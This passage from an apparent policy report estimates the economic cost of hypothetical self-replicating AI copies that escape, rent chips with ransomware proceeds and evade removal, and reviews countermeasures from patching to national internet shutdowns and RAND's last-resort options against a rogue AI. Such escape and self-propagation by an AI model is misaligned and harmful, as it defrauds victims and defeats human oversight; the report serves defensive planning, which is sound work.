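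By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempted attacks. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan hadn't seen one succeed. On 26 October the US cyber agency added the flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (Tom's Guide) describes the worst documented case, which came later. The hackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that looked vulnerable and broke into 24, which is a tenth of the likely targets and about 0.1% of the firewalls scanned. They also broke into one management server.

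Three weeks after the patch, some experts in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* thought people had exaggerated the threat. A working attack needed details of the target's memory that are hard to discover from outside. There were few break-ins, and the precautions can't be the main reason, because tens of millions of servers stayed online and unpatched. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted.

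Closing a site can make sense even if no attack follows. Suppose a government information site costs $10,000 a day to close and a breach would cost $2 million. Closing it for two days is worthwhile if that lowers the chance of a breach by more than one percentage point. On 21 October nobody knew the real chance of a breach, and German officials had expected attackers to move much faster. The case for closing is weaker for an airline or a bank, which would lose far more each day.

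Nobody appears to have published a total cost for the scare. Censys, which scans the internet, found 11.2 million PHP services running a fixed version after about a week. If each had taken a technician half an hour at $50 an hour, patching them would have cost $280 million. At two minutes each, it would have cost less than $20 million. The lower figure may be closer to the true cost, because large hosting companies patch in bulk. OVHcloud reports in *php2shell* that it protected more than 6 million websites by updating 5,000 servers.

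Neither figure includes lost business or the work that follows a patch. Attackers may have stolen passwords and access keys from a server before its owner patched it. *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that many organisations treated the incident as over too early, but concedes that replacing every password and key on an exposed server is slow and breaks other software. Mail.ru's *Аналитики оценили ущерб от кибератак для бизнеса в 2026 году* (2026) reports an estimate that investigation and rebuilding after a successful attack raise losses to between 1.2 and 1.8 times the cost of the downtime alone. The estimate comes from BI.ZONE, a Russian company that sells such services.

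The speed of patching also matters, because a replicator could exploit any unpatched vulnerability. *PHP exploitation in full force* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that Censys still counted 32.5 million vulnerable services after nearly a week. Only about a quarter of the services that reported their version had a fix. Owners upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release, and then the pace dropped sharply. The count of vulnerable services is somewhat too high, because some suppliers fix PHP without changing its version number. But *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that 73% of installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported.

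A confirmed replicator outbreak would probably prompt a similar emergency response, whatever the copies were doing. PHP2Shell involved two flaws and one set of patches. If copies kept finding new flaws and caused six scares a year at $300 million each, the response would cost $1.8 billion a year, even if every attack failed.

### From patches to disconnection

Defenders can take stronger measures than patching, but these generally cost more and affect more people uninvolved in the outbreak. The first three costs in the table are based on invented figures. The fourth is the estimated loss from the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which shut down its own systems to contain the intrusion, and the fifth is calculated below.

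| Measure | Example | Cost | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning devices | 2 million home devices at $20 each | $40 million | Those on servers |
| Checking cloud customers | 200,000 renters of AI chips at $250 each | $50 million | Those using stolen accounts or hacked servers |
| Withdrawing an AI service | One week, for a service earning $36.5 billion a year | $700 million in revenue | Those running open-weight models |
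| Disconnecting a company | A large manufacturer, for about five weeks | $2.5 billion | Those anywhere else |
| Shutting down a country's internet | The United States, for one week | About $61 billion | Those abroad, and any that stay dormant |

Consumers and internet providers do most of the work of cleaning home devices. More than 87% of devices infected by botnets like Mirai are on broadband networks, according to Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), who studied the removal of Mirai at a medium-sized provider. Many infections disappear without help, so at the rates seen with Mirai, quarantining customers would clean only an extra 18% of devices within two weeks. The $40 million in the table would therefore clean about 360,000 extra devices in that time, at $111 each.

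Cloud companies could check who is renting their AI chips and what for. The checks might be cheap, but they would delay honest customers, some of whom would move to less careful companies. The copies would also move to those companies unless most companies adopted the same checks.

Withdrawing an AI service would stop every copy that depends on it. The cost would exceed the lost revenue, because the service is worth more to most customers than they pay for it. Blocking only the stolen keys would be far cheaper, so a full withdrawal makes sense only if the company can't tell the copies' accounts from everyone else's.

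The Jaguar Land Rover figure includes damage that the attack would have caused anyway, so it overstates the cost of disconnection. It still shows roughly how expensive it is for a factory to go weeks without its computer systems.

### What a day without the internet costs

Estimates of the cost of a national internet shutdown usually start from the size of the economy:

daily cost = (yearly output ÷ 365) × share of output that depends on the internet × share of that output lost

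The United States produces roughly $32 trillion a year, or about $88 billion a day. If the digital economy accounts for a tenth of this, shutting all of it down would cost $8.8 billion a day, or about $61 billion a week.

The weakest assumption in this estimate is the share of output that depends on the internet. A tenth is roughly the share that official statistics count as the digital economy, but shops that take cards and factories that order parts online also need the internet. If half of all output stopped, the cost would be $44 billion a day. The cost could also be lower than estimated, because some digital work can continue offline and people can postpone many purchases by a day or two with little loss.

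A different method gives a much lower figure. In 2016 the consultancy Deloitte estimated that an internet shutdown in a highly connected country would cost $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For 340 million Americans, that is about $800 million a day, less than a tenth of the first figure. Some of the gap comes from inflation and greater use of the internet since then, but most of it reflects different assumptions about what people could still do offline.

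Both methods also treat every day as equally costly, although the daily loss can rise or fall as an outage continues. Past shutdowns provide little evidence about this, because no government has shut down the internet across a large, rich economy for a week. Shutdowns have mostly been in poorer countries or single regions, and often only on mobile phones.

### RAND's last resorts

A government that wanted to stop copies everywhere at once would have very few options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer assumed an AI that threatened human survival or the continuity of the US government, a far more serious threat than copies that steal money. He didn't estimate what any of the options would cost.

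The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, ordinary building materials might protect many computers inside data centres. The pulses could also wreck power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

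The second is to shut down the global internet. Vermeer considered three ways of doing it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all of them would have to act together.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. Nine are based in the United States. Stored records would keep many websites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead.
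- People could physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. Hitting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as private links and satellites.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and delete them, and organise that work without the internet.

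The third option is to release other AI systems. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread and use up computing power to deny it to the rogue AI, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. Defenders could run hunter/killer systems on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only small amounts of stolen computing power. However, a system independent enough to win might also be hard to control. Digital vermin would be very similar to replicators, and the owners of the machines they filled would bear the cost.

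Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing on plans in advance. His paper doesn't cover local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks these would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when people know where the AI is running. His conclusion is therefore less bleak for ordinary outbreaks, in which defenders could remove copies one place at a time.

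Officials would also need to identify who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it affected which international responses were possible.

### When to stop paying for removal

Suppose 1,000 copies survive the first clean-up and each takes $50 a day. They cost their victims about $18 million a year. A government can tolerate them, as the world tolerated Conficker, or pay for a campaign to remove them all. Ignoring interest, the campaign breaks even when

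cost of campaign = chance of success × years of harm avoided × yearly harm

The campaign is worth at most about $46 million if it has a 50% chance of success and the copies would otherwise last five years. Shutting down the US internet for a day would cost almost 200 times as much.

The campaign has to remove nearly all the copies to be worth even that. If it removed 99% of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten doubled every month, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven months. The last copies are also likely to be the hardest to find, so removing each one costs more and prevents less harm. A government might do better to pay every year to remove copies fast enough to stop their growth, and accept that some will survive.

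Tolerating the surviving copies looks less attractive if they might one day do something much worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that they cause a $10 billion disaster, the size of NotPetya. That adds $100 million to the expected yearly harm and makes the campaign worth up to about $296 million. A campaign that costs $200 million would break even if the chance of such a disaster were about 0.6% a year. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, so two governments that agreed about the thefts could reasonably disagree about whether to run the campaign.

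## Combining the factors into a range of losses

How much a government should spend on removing copies depends on how much the copies would cost if left running. That cost is the sum of direct losses, knock-on losses and response costs. The three scenarios below illustrate the calculation and are not forecasts.

The average loss per victim is one of the hardest inputs to choose. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* analyses about 38,000 paid insurance claims from American organisations. Half the losses were above $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000 and one in forty was above $5 million. A few huge claims pull the average above $1 million, but Verizon withheld the exact figure so that AI systems wouldn't spread it. These figures are probably too low, since they omit losses the policies didn't cover.

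| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies over a year | 1,000 if quiet, otherwise 10,000 | Illustrative |
| Cost of one chip | $48 a day | Illustrative |
| Average ransom paid | $100,000 | Illustrative |
| Share of ransomware victims who pay | 28% | Chainalysis, for 2025 |
| Average loss per ransomware victim | $1 million | Illustrative; the low end of what Verizon gives for all claims |
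| Loss to others for each dollar a victim loses | $0.50 | Illustrative; under $1 for Jaguar Land Rover, $4 for NotPetya |
| Cost for an organisation to check its systems | $10,000 | Illustrative |
| Loss from the CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, for the Fortune 500 without Microsoft |
| Size of the common failure | Five times as many machines as CrowdStrike's, for five times as long | Illustrative |

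### From a quiet year to a common failure

The quiet population runs on stolen chips and does nothing else. Over a year it takes $17.5 million worth of computing from the chips' owners. If 2,000 organisations (an illustrative number) check their systems, the response costs $20 million, which is more than the stolen computing is worth.

The crime-funded population rents its chips with ransom money. It needs $175 million a year, about a fifth of the ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025. At $100,000 per ransom, about 1,750 victims must pay each year. Only 28% of victims pay, so there are about 6,250 victims, who lose $6.25 billion, or roughly $1,700 per copy per day. Other businesses together lose half as much as the victims, and 100,000 organisations (also an illustrative number) check their systems.

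In the common-failure scenario, the same population also breaks a widely used program by accident. Five times as many machines go down as in the CrowdStrike outage, for five times as long, so the program's users lose 25 times as much, or $135 billion. Their customers and suppliers lose half that amount, and another 500,000 organisations (an illustrative figure) check their systems.

| | Quiet | Crime-funded | Common failure |
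|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | $17.5 million | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Knock-on loss | None | $3.1 billion | $205.6 billion |
| Response cost | $20 million | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Total | $37.5 million | $10.4 billion | $217.9 billion |

The crime-funded total is much higher than the $1.9 billion that 10,000 copies would cause if each dollar of ransom came with ten dollars of other losses. In the crime-funded case, victims lose about $36 for each dollar of ransom paid, because most of them suffer the interruption without paying.

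### Changing one factor at a time

The next table starts from the crime-funded total of $10.4 billion and changes a single input in each row.

| Input changed | Value that lowers the total | New total | Value that raises the total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1,000 | $1.9 billion | 100,000 | $95 billion |
| Loss per victim | $83,000 | $1.8 billion | $5.3 million | $51 billion |
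| Loss to others per dollar | $0 | $7.3 billion | $4 | $32 billion |
| Average ransom | $500,000 | $2.9 billion | $50,000 | $20 billion |
| Organisations that check | 10,000 | $9.5 billion | 1 million | $19 billion |

The number of copies affects the total most, partly because its assumed range is so wide. To sustain themselves, 100,000 copies would need $1.75 billion in ransoms, more than twice what Chainalysis traced worldwide in 2025. The $95 billion total is therefore unlikely unless the copies have other income.

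Loss per victim matters almost as much, and both of its values come from real data. Insurance Journal (2026) reports an average ransomware loss of $5.3 million, from claims that the insurance broker Willis analysed. That is close to IBM's 2026 average of $4.99 million for a data breach, which the law firm Baker Donelson reports in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The $83,000 is Verizon's median. Using it here would be a mistake because total loss is the number of victims multiplied by the average loss, and the median does not reflect how much the worst-hit victims lose.

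Higher ransoms lower total losses only if the copies stop attacking once they can pay their rent, since they then need fewer victims. Copies that tried to make as much money as possible would keep attacking.

A common failure matters more than any of these changes because it multiplies the total by 21. The crimes and the response to them then make up only about 5% of the loss. Restoring the machines twice as fast would save about $100 billion. For the quiet population, however, the response matters most. If 20,000 organisations checked their systems instead of 2,000, the total would rise to about $218 million, even with no extra theft.

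### Why the range is so wide

The number of copies is especially uncertain because growth compounds. When copies work alone, Crawley and Tanaka's equation has the solution

N(t) = N(0) × e^((κq − μ)t/τ)

where N(0) is the starting population and t is the time since the start. Suppose ten copies escape, an attempt takes a day, each success adds one copy and a fifth of the copies disappear each day. If 25% of attempts succeed, there are about 900 copies after 90 days. If 30% succeed, there are about 81,000. An error of five percentage points in the success rate therefore changes the population ninetyfold.

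An error that adds to the growth rate multiplies the population, so it makes sense to describe the uncertainty as a multiple, using a lognormal distribution. In this distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Suppose the loss is the product of four independent factors, and that for each we are 90% sure the true value lies between a tenth of our estimate and ten times it. Multiplying the extremes would suggest that the product could be out by 10,000 times either way. But all four factors would have to be at the same extreme at once, and errors in opposite directions usually cancel to some extent. The 90% range for the product is

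10^√4 = 100 times either way

If the median loss is $1 billion, the range runs from $10 million to $100 billion.

The mean is much higher than the median, because a hundredfold overestimate removes at most $1 billion from the loss while a hundredfold underestimate adds $99 billion. For a lognormal distribution,

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Each factor has a σ of about 1.4. For the product of four, σ is 1.4 × √4, or 2.8, so the mean is about 50 times the median, or $50 billion. The loss would exceed this mean only about 8% of the time, and the worst 5% of outcomes account for almost nine tenths of it. Someone who reports a typical loss of $1 billion and someone who reports an expected loss of $50 billion could be using exactly the same model.

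The factors are probably not independent. A more capable AI model would break into more machines, evade removal for longer and steal more per copy, so high values would tend to occur together. If the logarithms of the four factors were perfectly correlated, the product would be uncertain by 10,000 times either way, and its mean would be about six million times its median. If each pair of logarithms had a correlation of 0.5 instead, those figures would be about 1,450 times and 18,000 times.

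Some factors could also offset each other, which would narrow the range. Copies that steal more attract more attention, so they may not last as long. A large outbreak would also prompt a stronger response than a small one.

A median of $1 billion and a correlation of 0.5 give a mean of $18 trillion, which is implausible. Much of it comes from outcomes in which the loss exceeds a year's world output, about $120 trillion. If we cap every loss at that amount, the mean falls to about $1.2 trillion.

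A realistic maximum is probably much lower, since people would still grow food and heat their homes. Eling and Schnell's *The Impact Of Extreme Cyber Events On Capital Markets* reports that most published cyber scenarios cost up to 2% of GDP, and a few very extreme ones reach 10%. A cap of 10% of world output, or $12 trillion, would reduce the mean to about $390 billion. The choice of cap can therefore matter more than most of the inputs when the factors rise together. It matters much less when they are independent, as the $120 trillion cap then lowers the mean only from $50 billion to $48 billion.

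### Heavy tails in past cyber losses

A few events also make up most of the total losses in records of past incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019. The median loss was $47 million, but the average was about $175 million, and NotPetya alone accounted for nearly a fifth of the $18 billion total.

Researchers often describe such losses with a power law:

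chance that a loss exceeds x = (u/x)^b, for x above a threshold u

The exponent b shows how quickly large events become rare. (It is one less than the α in Florêncio and Herley's formula.) A loss ten times as large is 10^b times as rare. If b is below 1, the larger loss is less than ten times as rare, so larger events contribute more to the total than smaller ones do. If losses also have no upper limit, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of any real set of records keeps jumping as new, very large losses are added.

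*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of about 0.7 for thefts of personal data. At that value, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total number of stolen identities by about 2.6, even if thefts don't become more frequent. Financial losses may grow at a different rate, because a theft of ten times as many identities doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much.

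*What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) measures losses in money instead, using cyber incidents from a database of companies' operational losses. It models "cyber risks of daily life" separately from extreme ones. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the resulting exponent as 0.6 to 0.7. It also reports values of around 0.9 to 1 for some marine and fire insurance losses, so cyber losses are not unique in having a low exponent.

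The main disagreement is about whether the exponent is below 1. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) estimated it at 1.24, using complaints to the Gendarmerie, the French police force that covers mostly rural areas and the outskirts of towns. That value makes the average loss finite, and the paper concluded that insurers could cover the risk. But the complaints came from individuals and companies in those areas, so they may include few from the multinational companies that suffer the largest losses. The estimate also depends on the method, since two standard methods applied to the same complaints gave about 1.02 and 1.04, barely above 1.

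*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared several databases. Its preferred method gave exponents just below 1 for the cost of malicious attacks, but the margins of error all included 1. Each estimate is based on the largest 67 to 156 events. In one database, only about 5% of attacks had a known cost.

| Study | Data | What it measures | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 thefts and leaks, 2000–2008 | Stolen identities | 0.6 to 0.8 |
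| Eling and Wirfs | 1,579 incidents | Money | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | 60,985 complaints | Money | 1.24 |
| Eling and colleagues | 3,927 attacks with known costs, in two databases | Money | 0.84 to 0.97 |

A small change in the exponent can have a large effect on the average loss. Suppose losses start at $1 million. With an exponent of 0.7 and a maximum of $100 billion, the average loss is about $71 million, and raising the maximum to $10 trillion increases it to about $290 million. With an exponent of 1.24, the same change in the maximum increases the average only from $4.8 million to $5.1 million. No finite set of losses can settle whether the true distribution has an infinite mean, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure that real data come from such a distribution.

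Estimating the maximum from past events is risky too. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) studied 619 large breaches and found an even heavier tail, with an exponent that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It also estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which was expected to grow by half in five years. But hackers had already broken into nearly three billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, 15 times the estimated maximum, though the full number became public only in 2017. World output is a safer cap because it doesn't depend on which past disasters we know about.

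Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimate how often huge losses occur. They started with 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion, then added smaller events ("cyber kittens") from insurance claims, estimating their costs from the number of victims. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which implies an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85.

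They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020 to 2024 happens about once every 206 years and costs $100 billion to $250 billion. This implies that the largest recent event cost at most $2.5 billion, less than half of what Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike outage, so even $250 billion may be too low. The estimate also assumes that future events will resemble past ones, which people or ordinary software caused, but replicators could make very large events more frequent.

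### What a small chance of disaster does to the expected loss

As an illustration, suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance of costing $100 million, a 9% chance of costing $10 billion and a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion.

| Loss | Chance | Contribution to the expected loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 90% | $90 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | 9% | $900 million | 8% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 91% |

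The most likely loss is $100 million, which has a 90% chance of occurring. The expected loss is about $11 billion, 110 times as much, because the other 10% of cases involve far larger losses and account for almost all of it.

But nobody has measured the 1% chance of the worst case. If it were 0.1% and the difference went to the mildest case, the expected loss would be about $2 billion. At 2%, it would be about $21 billion. After a series of independent outbreaks without a disaster, a standard rule puts the 95% upper limit on the chance per outbreak at about three divided by the number of outbreaks. Showing that the chance is below 1% would therefore take about 300 harmless outbreaks, and there hasn't been a confirmed one yet.

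It is fair to call the $11 billion a guess that looks like a calculation. Leaving out the worst case wouldn't fix this, because that amounts to guessing that its probability is zero. It is more useful to work out how likely the trillion-dollar case must be to account for most of the expected loss, which in this example is about 0.1%. Two people who put its probability at 0.5% and 3% would calculate different expected losses, but most of the loss would come from the trillion-dollar case in both estimates.

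Bounds can be calculated without the probability. For 10,000 copies that steal to pay for the chips they rent, the lower bound is $175 million a year and the upper bound is world output, almost 700,000 times as much. That range is too wide for a finance ministry to set a budget, but bounds are useful for rejecting bad estimates, such as a claim that a million copies on rented chips would do only $1 million of damage.

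In a stress test, analysts assume that an event happens and work out who could cope with it. The Lloyd's scenarios do this for insurers. Beazley, an insurer, has a scenario called Lernaean Hydra for self-propagating malware, and also tests how sensitive its results are to the assumptions. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* offers a framework for events that range from ransomware outbreaks to IT failures across several sectors. A hospital that finds it couldn't keep treating patients through a month without its computers has learned something useful, whatever the chance of an outbreak. But it can't use a stress test alone to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on backups or on flood defences, because that also depends on how likely outbreaks and floods are.

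Expert elicitation produces probabilities. The organisers ask specialists for ranges as well as single numbers, test them on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those whose ranges usually contain the correct answer. This works best when the test questions resemble the real one, but there is no set of past replicator outbreaks to draw questions from. The result also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. If one expert puts the chance of the trillion-dollar case at 0.1% and another at 5%, the ordinary average is 2.55%, which adds $25.5 billion to the expected loss. The geometric average, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, is 0.7% and adds about $7 billion.
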